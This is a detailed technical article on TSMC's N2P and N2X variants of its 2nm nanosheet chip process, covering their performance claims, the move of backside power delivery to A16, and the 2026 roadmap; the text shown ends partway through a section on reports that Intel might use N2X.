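# TSMC's N2P and N2X: the enhanced versions of its 2nm chip process

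## The 2nm nanosheet process that N2P and N2X modify

N2P and N2X are processes that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) developed for making advanced computer chips. Both derive from N2, the company's first process to build transistors from stacked sheets of silicon. N2 has been in volume production since the fourth quarter of 2025. N2P is a general improvement on N2 in speed and power, while N2X is for chips that need the highest clock speeds. Both keep the basic construction of N2.

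TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, according to its annual report. Each customer designs for a particular process, or node, which is a fixed recipe of steps for depositing, patterning and etching material on a silicon wafer. The recipe comes with electrical models of the resulting transistors and with design rules, which set how small and how close together the features on the chip may be.

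*The Last Silicon Transistor* (Ye, Ernst and Khare, 2019) describes process names like "2nm" as a leftover from an earlier period of chipmaking, with no clear physical meaning today. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, from All About Industries, points out that the dimensions that matter, such as the spacing of gates and of the finest wires, differ among TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Their "2nm" chips therefore need not be alike.

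TSMC sells several versions of a node because its customers have different needs and because redoing a design is expensive. If a revised process keeps the old design rules, customers can reuse much of their existing work. In the 5nm family, for example, TSMC's page for high-performance computing lists N4P as 11% faster than the original N5, N4X as 6% faster than N4P with somewhat more leakage, and N4C as a cheaper variant, all with design rules compatible with N5. The suffixes P and X mean much the same in the 2nm family.

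### From fins to nanosheets

A transistor is a switch. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate, whose voltage turns the current on or off.

In the oldest design, the planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon and the gate covers only its top. This worked well while channels were long. As chipmakers shortened them, the voltage on the drain began to open another path for current. Ye and colleagues describe charge flowing beneath the region that the gate controls, so that the transistor never switched off completely. This leakage wastes power and heats the chip even when the circuit is idle.

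Chipmakers responded by thinning the channel and wrapping the gate around more of it. In a FinFET, the channel stands up from the surface as a narrow fin, and the gate covers three of its sides. Intel sold the first such chips in 2011, and TSMC followed in 2014 with its 16nm process, according to TSMC's *Transistor Structure*. But the bottom of the fin stays attached to the silicon below, and some current still leaks through it.

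Fins also can't keep getting thinner. Lammers, a contributing writer at Semiconductor Digest, reported an explanation from Victor Moroz of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software. Etching sets a fin's width, with a standard deviation of about 0.6nm. If the intended width is below roughly 5.5nm, some fins will come out near 3.5nm and risk collapsing. A nanosheet's thickness depends instead on the growth of a crystal layer, which manufacturers control to within 0.2nm.

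A nanosheet transistor, also called a gate-all-around transistor, replaces the fin with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, each completely surrounded by the gate. Because every part of the channel is close to the gate, the gate's electric field outweighs the drain's throughout the sheet. This reduces leakage compared with a fin, which has a gate on only three sides.

To make the stack, the manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon germanium, then applies a chemical that dissolves only the silicon germanium. This leaves the silicon sheets suspended between the source and drain. The manufacturer then fills the gaps around them, almost one layer of atoms at a time, first with insulator and then with the gate metal.

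Nanosheets also restore designers' freedom to vary the width of a transistor's channel, which fins had restricted. A wider channel carries more current and switches faster, but it uses more power. Fins cannot vary much in height without getting in the way of the wiring above, so a FinFET designer can adjust the channel's width only by adding or removing whole fins. Sheets can be almost any width, and Ye and colleagues note that IBM Research has made them from 8 to 50nm across.

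### Standard cells and NanoFlex

Engineers assemble a chip from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation or store a bit, instead of laying out billions of transistors one at a time. Taller cells have room for wider sheets, which carry more current, while shorter cells take up less area and use less power.

N2 comes with libraries of both short and tall cells, under the name NanoFlex, and customers can mix the two within a single block of the design (TSMC, 2024). Each tick of a chip's clock has to last long enough for the slowest chain of logic, the critical path, to finish. Speeding up any other chain doesn't allow a faster clock, so a designer can use tall cells on the critical path and short ones in the rest of the block. In a talk covered by Gianfagna (2024) in *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM*, Geoffrey Yeap,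 who led the development of N2, said designers reach a target frequency by using tall cells selectively in this way.

Designers can also choose a transistor's threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which it turns on. A lower threshold makes the transistor faster but increases the current it leaks when off. N2 offers six thresholds across a range of 200 millivolts. LaPedus, a journalist who covers the chip industry, gives the subthreshold swing of N2's transistors as 60.1 millivolts per decade, close to the physical limit of about 60 for a conventional transistor at room temperature. This means that below the threshold, each 60.1-millivolt reduction in gate voltage cuts the current tenfold. If the swing holds over the whole range, transistors with the lowest threshold leak about 2,000 times as much current as those with the highest.

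### Why one gain appears as two numbers

Foundries usually state the benefit of a new process twice, as a gain in speed at the same power and as a saving of power at the same speed. Both follow from an approximate formula for the power that a chip consumes:

P ≈ αCV²f + leakage power

Here α is the activity factor, the fraction of the circuit that switches in an average clock cycle. C is the capacitance of the transistors and wires, or the charge they store per volt. V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Voltage is squared because a higher voltage moves more charge at each switching and also puts more energy into each unit of charge. Leakage power is the supply voltage multiplied by the leakage current, and the chip uses it even when nothing switches.

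A transistor charges the next one faster when the supply voltage is higher, so each clock speed requires a minimum voltage. Better transistors, or wires with less capacitance, lower that minimum. A designer can then keep the old frequency and reduce the voltage to save power, or keep the voltage up and raise the frequency until power consumption returns to its earlier level.

TSMC claims that N2 uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed or runs 10 to 15% faster at the same power. A rough calculation shows that both figures describe the same improvement. In the middle of a chip's working range, frequency rises roughly in proportion to voltage, so switching power rises with about the cube of frequency. Using the power saved to run the chip faster would therefore multiply its speed by the cube root of 1/0.75 to 1/0.70, a gain of 10 to 13%. A customer can't get both full figures together but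 can get some of each benefit. By the same rule, a chip that ran 5% faster would still use 13 to 19% less power.

### Getting power to the transistors

The voltage that reaches a transistor is lower than the voltage that enters the chip, a loss the switching-power formula doesn't include. According to imec, a Belgian research institute for chip technology, current enters from the package and descends through 15 to 20 layers of metal wiring, which become narrower and more resistive toward the transistors. The voltage lost on the way is called IR drop, after the product of current (I) and resistance (R). Designers normally allow about 10% for it. Because switching power rises with the square of the voltage, raising the supply by 10% to cover the loss raises switching power by 21%.

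Chips have long used this arrangement, called front-side power delivery. Power and signal lines share the same layers, and imec estimates that power lines take up at least 20% of the routing space.

Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the back of the wafer. The manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual, turns the wafer over, bonds it to a second wafer for support, and grinds the original silicon down to a few hundred nanometers. Short vertical connections then carry power in from wires on the back, which can be much thicker because they no longer share space with the signal wiring.

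Estimates of how much backside power delivery reduces IR drop vary widely. In a simulation of one of Arm's processors, Arm and imec found that combining it with power rails buried beneath the transistors cut IR drop to a seventh. Dan Dechene of IBM Research put the reduction at 20 to 30% in Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. Estimates of the effect on frequency and area are much closer. Dechene said maximum frequency would rise by 2 to 6% and area would shrink by 5 to 15%, and a later simulation of a high-performance Arm block, in imec's *Backside power delivery*, gave 6% and 16%.

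However, backside power requires extra process steps. The backside connections have to line up to within 10nm with features on the front of a wafer that bonding has slightly distorted. The manufacturer also grinds away silicon that would otherwise help spread heat. In *IEDM 2025*, an analysis for the chip research firm TechInsights, Jones (2025) reported hearing that makers of high-performance chips want backside power, while makers of phone chips do not because of its cost. TSMC has divided its products in the same way. N2, N2P and N2X deliver power from the front, while A16, a related process for data-center chips, delivers it from the back through contacts that reach the transistors directly, as TSMC's diagrams for the VLSI Symposium (2026) show.

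With front-side power delivery, any improvement has to come from the existing route. N2 makes two changes for this purpose, one of which is a new capacitor. When many transistors switch at once, they draw current faster than the supply outside the chip can respond, and the voltage briefly dips. A capacitor on the chip reduces the dip by supplying a small amount of charge stored close to the transistors. TSMC's version for N2, the super-high-performance metal-insulator-metal capacitor (SHPMIM), consists of metal layers separated by insulator. *TSMC Shares More Info on 2nm* (Shilov, 2023) reported that it stores more than twice as much charge per area as its predecessor and has half the resistance, so it can also release the charge faster. Smaller dips let designers run the clock closer to its limit.

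The other change is to the redistribution layer, the wiring at the top of the chip that spreads current from the package connections. TSMC now makes it from copper instead of aluminum. According to Shilov, this lowers the layer's own resistance by 30% and that of its vertical connections by 60%.

### TSMC's claims for N2, and the evidence behind them

TSMC usually compares N2 with N3E, the most widely used reference point in its 3nm family. Besides the figures for speed and power, it claims that N2 has about 15% higher chip density, the number of transistors that fit in a given area of a typical chip. TSMC defines a typical chip as 50% logic, 30% SRAM (the fast memory built into processors) and 20% analog circuits. For logic alone, the density gain is up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*.

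The two density figures are consistent if the memory also shrank. Yeap gave N2's SRAM density as 38.1 megabits per square millimeter, against 32 for the 5nm generation. If N3E's memory was no denser than the 5nm generation's and analog circuits did not shrink, a chip with TSMC's mix of circuits would need 87% of its former area, a density gain of 15%. A chip with more analog circuitry would gain less.

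Most of the public device data on N2 comes from a paper that Yeap presented at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) in December 2024. Its abstract, on TSMC's *Logic* research page, reports a 15% speed gain or a 30% power reduction, and an increase in chip density by a factor of more than 1.15. TSMC usually gives ranges for these figures, and the abstract's single values are near the top of them. LaPedus reports in *Intel, TSMC To Describe Next-Gen Transistors at IEDM* that N2's high-density cells run 14 to 15% faster than N3E's at every supply voltage, but that they save 35% of the power at higher voltages and only 24% at lower ones.

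Gianfagna reported that at 0.5 volts, nanosheets increased speed by 20% and cut standby power by 75%. The lower standby power matters most for devices that spend much of their time idle, such as phones.

Some of N2's improvement comes from its contacts and wiring rather than its nanosheets. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) reports that a new form of tungsten contact lowers the resistance at the gate by 55%. This alone speeds up a ring oscillator, a simple test circuit, by about 6%. Patterning the first metal layer in one exposure instead of several cuts the capacitance of a standard cell by nearly 10%, which lowers C in the power formula at any voltage.

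The paper also reported that a 256-megabit test memory had an average yield (the share of working chips) above 80% and a peak yield above 90%. Jones considered these yields excellent for that stage of development.

Jones was harsh about the rest of the paper and called it marketing. It omits gate and wire spacing and memory cell size, and its graphs show relative performance without units. One graph from the presentation, which TSMC left out of the final version, showed power efficiency rising 55% from 3nm to 2nm, but the announced improvement was 30%. Part of the mismatch for that step may come from how the improvement is expressed, since 55% more work per unit of energy is the same as 35% less energy for the same work, and LaPedus reported a 35% saving at higher voltages. Jones found similar gaps at every node from 7nm onward.

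The conference figures are therefore TSMC's own baseline for the process, published a year before volume production began. Jones relied partly on other evidence, including TechInsights' measurements of N3E chips, to compare N2 with its competitors, and ranked it ahead of Intel's and Samsung's comparable processes in logic density but behind Intel's 18A in speed.

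## N2P: from a backside-power plan in 2023 to a faster version of N2

TSMC added N2P to its roadmap in April 2023 as a version of N2 with backside power delivery, due in 2026 (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Outlines 2nm Plans*). A month later, at its European symposium, the company said that moving the power lines to the back would make chips 10 to 12% faster and shrink their logic by 10 to 15%, according to Shilov, with volume production in late 2026 or early 2027. The speed gain would have been about as large as the one TSMC claims for the whole step from N3E to N2.

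The 2023 plan gave makers of phone chips no obvious upgrade within the N2 family. TSMC announced only two successors to N2 that year: N2P, with backside power, and N2X. It intended N2X for high-performance computing (HPC), a category that includes server processors, AI accelerators and PC processors. The *Letter to Shareholders* in TSMC's 2023 annual report also recommended the backside version for specific HPC applications.

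In April 2024 TSMC moved backside power to a new process, A16. N2P became an improved N2 with ordinary front-side power, still due in late 2026 (Shilov, *TSMC 2nm Update*, 2024). A year later, *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) cited TSMC as saying that A16 is largely N2P with backside power, so designers can reuse circuit blocks between them. What TSMC called N2P in 2023 therefore resembles today's A16 more than today's N2P, and the performance figures from 2023 do not apply to the current N2P.

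### Why TSMC separated the two

TSMC gave no clear reason when it made the change. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*, suggested that complexity and cost were part of the reason. Shilov described TSMC's direct backside contacts as more complex and expensive than the industry's other two approaches, imec's and Intel's.

TSMC's executives have since talked mostly about differences among customers. In July 2024 C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, told analysts that A16 was a "separate offering" for specific HPC products with complex signal wiring and dense power networks. He said N2P would serve both smartphones and HPC, according to the transcript in Refinitiv's *Q2 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024).

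Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, explained more fully in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* that phone chips consume relatively little power, so front-side delivery is sufficient for them and keeps costs down. HPC processors can consume a thousand watts or more. At about 0.75 volts, a thousand-watt processor draws more than 1,300 amperes, while a 5-watt phone chip draws about 7. The larger processor spreads its current over a bigger area, which narrows the gap at any one point, but it still benefits more from thicker power lines.

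Backside power also takes design work. Zhang said that A16 requires "a quite significant new design", mainly in how the circuits connect to the power supply, but much of the cell library needs only small changes. Frazzoli (2024) reported in *Innovations from the 2024 TSMC Technology Symposium* that customers can move 86% of standard cells directly from N2P to A16, while the rest need further optimization. A16's contacts help because they do not enlarge the cells. In *Q&A With TSMC on Next-Gen Foundry*, an interview posted by Nenni, Zhang contrasted them with conventional backside designs, which use cell area for a vertical connection from back to front.

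These are good reasons for selling two processes, but they may not be why TSMC changed its plan between the two symposiums. Technical trouble is one possibility, although there is no sign of it in the dates TSMC announced in 2024. The old plan would have brought backside power to volume production in late 2026 or early 2027, and the new plan had A16 due in the second half of 2026. According to a news report reposted on SemiWiki, Zhang told reporters that TSMC had developed A16 faster than expected because of demand from AI chip companies.

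TSMC also does not seem to have thought that its main 2nm process needed backside power to compete. In October 2023, Wei told analysts that TSMC's 2nm technology was more advanced than Intel's 18A even without backside power, according to a transcript published by TrendForce.

### What N2P keeps from N2

In the abstract of its 2024 conference paper, TSMC describes N2P as a version of N2 that is 5% faster and has "full GDS compatibility". GDS is a file format that records the shapes on every layer of a chip, so a layout drawn for N2 should also work for N2P without redrawing. This includes any blocks bought from other companies, such as memory interfaces.

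Even if the layout stays the same, designers have to check the chip again with N2P's electrical models. Faster transistors change the timing of every path, and signals that arrive too early can cause errors, as late ones can. Zhang described a similar arrangement in the 3nm family, where customers can largely reuse the physical design but may have to characterize it "a little bit differently".

The abstract and TSMC's technology pages do not identify any change to the nanosheets, contacts or wiring that would account for N2P's 5% improvement. If the compatible layout means that the drawn shapes are the same, the gain probably comes from something the layout file doesn't specify, such as contact resistance, layer thickness or the choice of material. Such a change could be large enough, since N2's tungsten contact alone produced a gain of about 6% in a test circuit. TSMC has not confirmed this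 inference.

N2P keeps other parts of N2. TSMC offers NanoFlex across the whole family, and Tom's Hardware lists the same high-performance capacitor for N2 and N2P. TSMC also advertises essentially the same density for both, with N2P at 1.2 times the logic density and 1.15 times the chip density of N3E, so a design moved from N2 to N2P should result in a chip of the same size.

### Do the claimed gains add up?

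TSMC says that N2P is 18% faster than N3E at the same power, or uses 36% less power at the same speed. These figures replaced the broader ranges that *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* (Shilov, 2024) listed in May 2024, which were a speed gain of 15 to 20% and a power reduction of 30 to 40%. The later figures are near the middle of those ranges.

Wei said the smaller step, from N2 to N2P, raises speed by 5% or cuts power by 5 to 10%. Combining these gains with TSMC's figures for N2 gives a range to compare with the direct claim.

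| Comparison | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| N2 against N3E | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower |
| N2P against N2 | 5% higher | 5–10% lower |
| The two steps combined | 15.5–21% higher | 29–37% lower |
| TSMC's direct claim, N2P against N3E | 18% higher | 36% lower |

The speed figures are consistent with each other. Multiplying the gains gives a combined gain of 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155) to 20.8% (1.15 × 1.05 = 1.208), and 18% is close to the middle of that range. If N2P is 18% faster than N3E and 5% faster than N2, then N2 is about 12% faster than N3E. The single figure of 15% in the conference abstract fits less well, because it would make N2P less than 3% faster than N2.

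With a 36% saving, a chip on N2P would use 0.64 times as much power as the same chip on N3E. N2 uses 0.70 to 0.75 times as much as N3E, so N2P should use about 9 to 15% less power than N2. Wei put that saving at 5 to 10%. Both ranges can be right only if N2 uses at least 29% less power than N3E, and the abstract gives 30%.

The speed and power claims are largely consistent, although the speed claim implies that N2 is in the middle of its range and the power claim implies that it is near the top. As a rough rule, switching power rises with the cube of frequency, so a 30% power saving corresponds to a 12.6% speed gain. A further 5% brings the total speed gain to 18%.

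Rounding could explain some of the remaining difference. If TSMC rounds power savings to the nearest five percentage points, it would report a 12% saving as 10%.

The choice of test circuit and voltage may matter more. LaPedus reported that N2's high-density cells use 35% less power at higher voltages but only 24% less at lower ones. A further 5 to 10% reduction would bring the total saving to 38 to 42% at higher voltages and 28 to 32% at lower ones. TSMC's 36% falls between these ranges, so it could come from an intermediate voltage or from a different circuit than the one used for the comparison with N2.

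The press and TSMC do disagree on one figure, N2P's speed gain over N2. The tables from Shilov and Tom's Hardware give 5 to 10%, while TSMC and Wei give 5%. If N2 is at least 10% faster than N3E, and N2P is 18% faster than N3E, then N2P can be at most about 7% faster than N2, so the upper end of the press range is too high.

### Why N2P may become the main version

TSMC says on its technology page that N2P "could account for the majority of N2 adoptions". It gives no detailed forecast, but this is plausible. A customer with an N2 design can get more speed or lower power by moving to N2P, without a new layout. A customer starting a new design has little reason to choose the original N2 once N2P is available, unless TSMC charges much more for N2P or the customer needs chips sooner.

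N2P also has a wide potential market in phones and HPC. TSMC's 2024 annual report lists it among the processes for premium phones. Some of the largest data-center chips will likely use A16 instead, but many PC and server processors don't need A16's more expensive power delivery.

TSMC doesn't define an "adoption". If it means a customer's decision to design a chip for the process, N2P could account for most adoptions but not most production, because one popular phone chip can use more wafers than many smaller products combined.

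### The first N2P chips

The first public results from N2P products come from phones. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek announced the Dimensity 9600 Pro, its first phone chip on N2P, in September 2026, according to Begeek's *Qualcomm devancé par MediaTek dans la course au 2 nm* (2026). Qualcomm's competing flagship is also a 2nm design, as Jonnalagadda (2026) noted in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 vs. MediaTek Dimensity 9600 Pro*.

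新浪科技's *天玑 9600 Pro 初体验* (2026), a launch-day first look from the Chinese portal Sina, reported a 61% reduction in power for MediaTek's chip when several processor cores run together. It also reported that the chip used 4.0 watts while running the game Genshin Impact at its full frame rate and very high graphics quality. Sina did not make clear who measured these figures or under what conditions.

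N2P cannot account for the whole 61% power saving. Even if it delivered the full 36% saving TSMC claims over N3E, other changes to the chip would have to cut the remaining power by 39%. Sina credits the multi-core saving to the chip's two largest cores, and the gaming result to a new graphics processor and neural rendering, which uses AI to produce part of the image.

Before its release, the Vivo X500 Pro Max, a phone with the same chip, passed 4,000 points on the single-core test of Geekbench, a widely used benchmark, and 13,000 on the multi-core test, according to Gizchina's *Vivo X500 Pro Max Just Broke 4,000 Points on Geekbench* (2026). These scores measure speed but not power. A designer can raise them by improving the cores or by running them at a higher voltage, so they cannot confirm a speed gain at the same power.

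Tests that record power as well as speed are more useful, especially at several clock frequencies. They can show whether a phone with an N2P chip does more work per unit of energy than one with a 3nm chip. It is much harder to tell how much of the difference comes from N2P, because MediaTek changed the processor cores, graphics processor and AI accelerator at the same time as the process, as La Rocco reported in *Dimensity 9600 Pro*. Memory, cooling and software also affect the result. Variation between two samples of the same phone could hide a 5% advantage over N2.

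MediaTek's Dimensity 9600M might allow a closer comparison. MediaTek announced this 3nm chip alongside the 9600 Pro, according to TechSpot's *MediaTek goes all-in on flagships with its first 2nm smartphone chip* (2026). If the two chips share a core design, testers could run that core at the same frequency on both and compare power consumption. Differences in cache and in the core's physical layout would still affect the result.

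A cleaner test would measure the same core, implemented in both processes, over a range of voltages. TSMC has used a common Arm core to compare N2P with A16, and its figures for the VLSI Symposium show that A16 is faster and up to 10% denser. Using a common core avoids the design differences that complicate the phone tests, but the figures come from TSMC, which sells both processes.

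## N2X: the maximum-frequency version and its place on the 2026 roadmap

N2X is the third in a line of TSMC processes for chips that run at very high clock speeds. TSMC's *The Future is Now* introduced the first, N4X, in December 2021 and explained that the X stands for "ultimate performance and maximum clock frequencies". The line is for high-performance computing (HPC) chips, which consume about a hundred to nearly a thousand watts. Switching accounts for a larger share of their power than it does in other chips.

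### N4X and N3X

TSMC designed N4X for overdrive, which means running a chip above its usual supply voltage to make it faster. It claimed a speed gain of up to 15% over N5 at 1.2 volts and allowed customers to use higher voltages. Because switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, a circuit uses about 2.6 times as much energy per switch at 1.2 volts as at 0.75 volts. That is practical in a desktop or server with a large cooler but not in a phone.

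In N4X, TSMC also lowered the resistance and capacitance of selected metal wiring layers and added a denser capacitor that could make a finished product 2 to 3% faster by limiting dips in voltage.

N4X's higher speed comes with more leakage, an increase that TSMC described as slight in 2021 and now describes as moderate on its technology page. The page lists speed gains of 11% from N5 to N4P and 6% from N4P to N4X. Together these come to almost 18%, more than the 15% TSMC first announced. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the gain depends on the voltage.

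N3X is the equivalent of N2X in the 3nm family. It is 5% faster than N3P in the same area, and TSMC says that tests on manufactured chips confirmed both the speed and a "minor" leakage penalty. N3X also accepts up to 1.2 volts, according to Shilov. Customers can instead keep the same frequency and use N3X to lower the supply voltage or save area. For example, a design that needed a mixture of two-fin and three-fin cells to reach its target frequency can use only two-fin cells on N3X, which saves 9% of the area.

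TSMC added N2X to its roadmap in April 2023, together with the original N2P, and in April 2025 scheduled it for 2027. heise online's *Global market leader* reported an expected 10% increase in peak clock speed. N2P is due in the second half of 2026, so N2X would follow the P version by about a year, as in the N4 and N3 families. N4P entered volume production in 2023 and N4X in 2024. TSMC planned N3P for 2024 and brought N3X into volume production in 2025.

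### Where the 10% comes from

TSMC attributes 5% of N2X's speed gain to a very fast standard cell and another 5% to a high-speed transistor. The two gains multiply, so the total is 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, or about 10%. A processor core that runs at 4.0 GHz on N2P would reach 4.2 GHz with one element and 4.4 GHz with both.

This assumes that the whole critical path speeds up by the same proportion. Wires cause part of a signal's delay, and TSMC doesn't specify whether its figures include that part. If a fifth of the delay comes from wires that N2X leaves unchanged, the path becomes about 8% faster and the core reaches only 4.3 GHz. Reading from the core's built-in memory can also limit the frequency, and faster logic doesn't shorten that read time.

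Designers insert the high-speed transistor only in critical paths. A clock cycle lasts 250 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at 4.0 GHz and 227 picoseconds at 4.41 GHz. Any path that already finishes within 227 picoseconds can keep its ordinary transistors. A path that takes 235 picoseconds needs a speedup of less than 4%, so one of the two elements is enough. Only paths that take more than about 238 picoseconds need both.

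Selective placement matters because fast transistors can leak much more than ordinary ones. TSMC hasn't explained how the N2X transistor gains its speed, but one common method is to lower the threshold voltage. Lowering it by just 18 millivolts doubles the leakage, given the subthreshold swing that LaPedus gave for N2.

If the fast transistor leaked five times as much as the ordinary one, using it for 5% of the transistors on a chip would raise total leakage by 20%, and using it for all of them would raise leakage by 400%. On a chip where leakage had made up a tenth of the power, the first design would use 2% more power and the second 40% more. These inputs are illustrative, since TSMC has published neither the leakage of the new transistor nor the share of a chip that needs it.

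Using the fast standard cell widely could also reduce a design's density and increase its switching power, even if leakage stayed low. Faster cells are usually larger, but TSMC doesn't give this cell's area or capacitance, and it mentions selective placement only for the transistor.

According to press accounts, N2X also tolerates higher voltages than N2P. That would fit the purpose of the X line, but TSMC hasn't confirmed it. The company doesn't mention voltage in its description of N2X, although it did so explicitly for N4X. In the range where frequency rises in proportion to voltage, a 10% higher maximum voltage would raise clock speed by up to 10%, on top of the gain from the cells and transistors, and would increase switching power by a third.

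### Why A16's 10% is a different gain

TSMC says that A16 is 8 to 10% faster than N2P or uses 15 to 20% less power, and that it fits up to 10% more transistors into a chip of the same size. Its speed gain is about the same as N2X's or slightly smaller, but it comes from backside power delivery. This can benefit all the circuits on the chip, including the great majority that aren't on a critical path.

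When TSMC announced A16 in 2024, it specified that the speed gain applied at the same supply voltage, and its power figures are consistent with this. A chip that is 8 to 10% faster than necessary can run at its old speed on 7 to 9% less voltage. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, the chip then uses 14 to 17% less power. That is close to TSMC's figure of 15 to 20%, and shorter signal wires could account for the rest.

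The same arithmetic would give N2X a power saving of about 18%, but it leaves out the leakage and capacitance that fast cells and transistors tend to add. TSMC does not claim a power saving for N2X, though the comparison table in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists its power as "lower" than N2P's, without a number.

A large AI accelerator divides its work among thousands of similar units, so a designer can add throughput either by raising the clock or by adding units. Moving a 1,000-watt accelerator from N2P to N2X could raise its clock by 10% at the same voltage. The accelerator would do 10% more work, but if nearly all its power goes into switching, it would consume at least 1,100 watts, so each operation would use at least as much energy as before.

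On A16, the designer could instead use the higher density to fit 10% more units into the same area and keep the same clock speed. The chip would again do 10% more work, but because each unit would use 15 to 20% less power, it would consume 880 to 935 watts. An operator whose data center has a fixed supply of electricity would much prefer the A16 chip.

The speed of a PC processor is often limited by how quickly its critical path can switch, rather than by power. Many programs, including games, depend heavily on one or two cores and don't finish sooner when more are added. While the other cores are idle, the chip has power to spare. N2X raises that speed limit without the extra wafer bonding and redesigned power network that A16 requires.

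Heat may also favor N2X. A core at maximum frequency concentrates a lot of power in a small area, and backside processing removes silicon that would help spread the heat. But a fast core also draws current in sudden bursts, and A16's thicker power lines would reduce the resulting voltage dips. TSMC has published no comparison of N2X and A16 on the same core, which a designer would need to decide between them. For this decision, a server processor with a hundred or more busy cores is more like an accelerator than a PC processor.

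### The April 2026 roadmap

At its North American symposium in April 2026, TSMC divided its future processes into two tracks. For phones and other consumer devices, where cost and the reuse of existing designs matter most, it plans a new process every year. This track runs from N2 through N2P and N2U to A14 and A13. For AI and HPC, it plans a larger step every two years with backside power, beginning with A16 and followed by A12 in 2029.

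Tom's Hardware listed A16 under 2027 and described this as a slip from 2026. Zhang partly disagreed, saying that A16 would be ready for production in 2026 but that "actual product ramp depends on customers", and TSMC expected volume production to begin in 2027. His account is plausible because a process can be ready some time before the first customer needs it in quantity, although an outsider can't tell whether a process is waiting for customers or slightly late.

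N2X kept its 2027 date. Tom's Hardware said that A16 does not replace it, and discussed it alongside A16 and A12 as a process for maximum performance. N2X doesn't fully fit either track, because it lacks the backside power that defines the AI processes and few phones could use the extra speed. The comparison table has no X version of A14, so N2X has no listed successor.

TSMC (2026) introduced N2U as a further extension of the 2nm platform. It is 3 to 4% faster than N2P or uses 8 to 10% less power, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*. Its logic density is also 2 to 3% higher. TSMC gets these gains by adjusting the process and the circuit layouts together, a method called design-technology co-optimization.

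Chip designers can reuse circuit blocks from N2P on N2U. Tom's Hardware gave the example of a company that makes a high-end chip on N2P in 2027 and reuses that chip's blocks for a mid-range chip on N2U in 2028. The article's table put N2U's volume production in 2027, but the article's text and later reports point to 2028.

N2U offers less than half of N2X's speed gain, but it is probably useful to more customers because it also saves power and area, and TSMC has cited no leakage penalty for it.

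### The Munich workshop and the status of N2X

TSMC presented its plans again on November 24, 2026, at a workshop for customers and design partners in Munich. It expected most customers to stay on N2P at first, then move to N2U and later to A14, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the German site ComputerBase. N2U would be the last optimization of the 2nm process.

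A14 is TSMC's next full generation, with a second version of the nanosheet transistor and front-side power. TSMC plans pilot production in 2027 and series production in 2028, according to Elektronikpraxis' *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026). Customers can already begin designing for it. Two days after the workshop, Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* that TSMC had released version 0.9 of the design kit, the models and rules that chip designers work from.

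Set against N2P, the four follow-on processes compare as follows.

| Process | Speed | Power at the same speed | Density | Power delivery | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2X | 10% higher | no figure from TSMC | no figure from TSMC | front | 2027 |
| A16 | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | chip density up to 10% higher | back | 2027 |
| N2U | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | logic density 2–3% higher | front | 2028 |
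| A14 | up to 14% higher | up to 23% lower | logic density over 20% higher | front | 2028 |

A14 weakens the case for N2X because it is due only about a year later and should run up to 4% faster, with large savings in power and area. The speed figures for the two processes may not apply to the same conditions, and A14's is a maximum. Moving to A14 will also cost more because it requires new design tools and circuit blocks. Still, a processor maker that plans a new design about every two years might reasonably skip N2X and wait. IT之家 mentioned a report that AMD is considering A14 for its Zen 7 server chips.

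A14 may include part of what N2X offers. TSMC's technology page lists A14 as up to 15% faster than N2. Since N2P is 5% faster than N2, A14 should be only about 10% faster than N2P, but the new claim is 14%. Shilov attributed the gain to "Boost Cells". If these are especially fast standard cells, as the name suggests, A14 will have a counterpart to the first of N2X's two elements.

Schilling wrote in *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, a report on A14 for the German site Hardwareluxx, that N2X "recedes into the background". Other accounts of the workshop fit this description. Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029*, dated December 3, lists A16 for 2027, N2U and A14 for 2028, and A13 and A12 for 2029, but has no entry for N2X.

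Such an omission is weak evidence that TSMC has cancelled a process. *TSMC Open Innovation Platform (OIP)*, Rißka's report from the workshop for ComputerBase, covers the new processes under a heading about efficient chips that lists N2P, N2U, A14, A13 and A12. The heading also omits A16, which TSMC plainly still intends to make. N2X, which gives up some efficiency for speed, would be an odd choice for such a list.

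TSMC's technology page is also some evidence that TSMC has not dropped N2X. On November 29, five days after the workshop, the page still described N2X with both of its 5% gains. But it gives no production date, and TSMC may not have revised it.

TSMC has not announced a cancellation or a new date for N2X. The company most likely left N2X out of a presentation about the route most customers will take because it expects few of them to use N2X. The 2027 date from April is therefore the latest available, but it has less support than the dates for A16 and N2U, which TSMC repeated in November.

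### The Razor Lake reports

A large customer would make N2X's future more secure, and N2X briefly seemed to have one in August 2026. A leaker known as Jaykihn claimed that Intel would use N2X for Razor Lake, the PC processor family planned to follow Nova Lake. N2X is best suited to products like high-clock PC processors, and Intel already buys some of its chips from TSMC.

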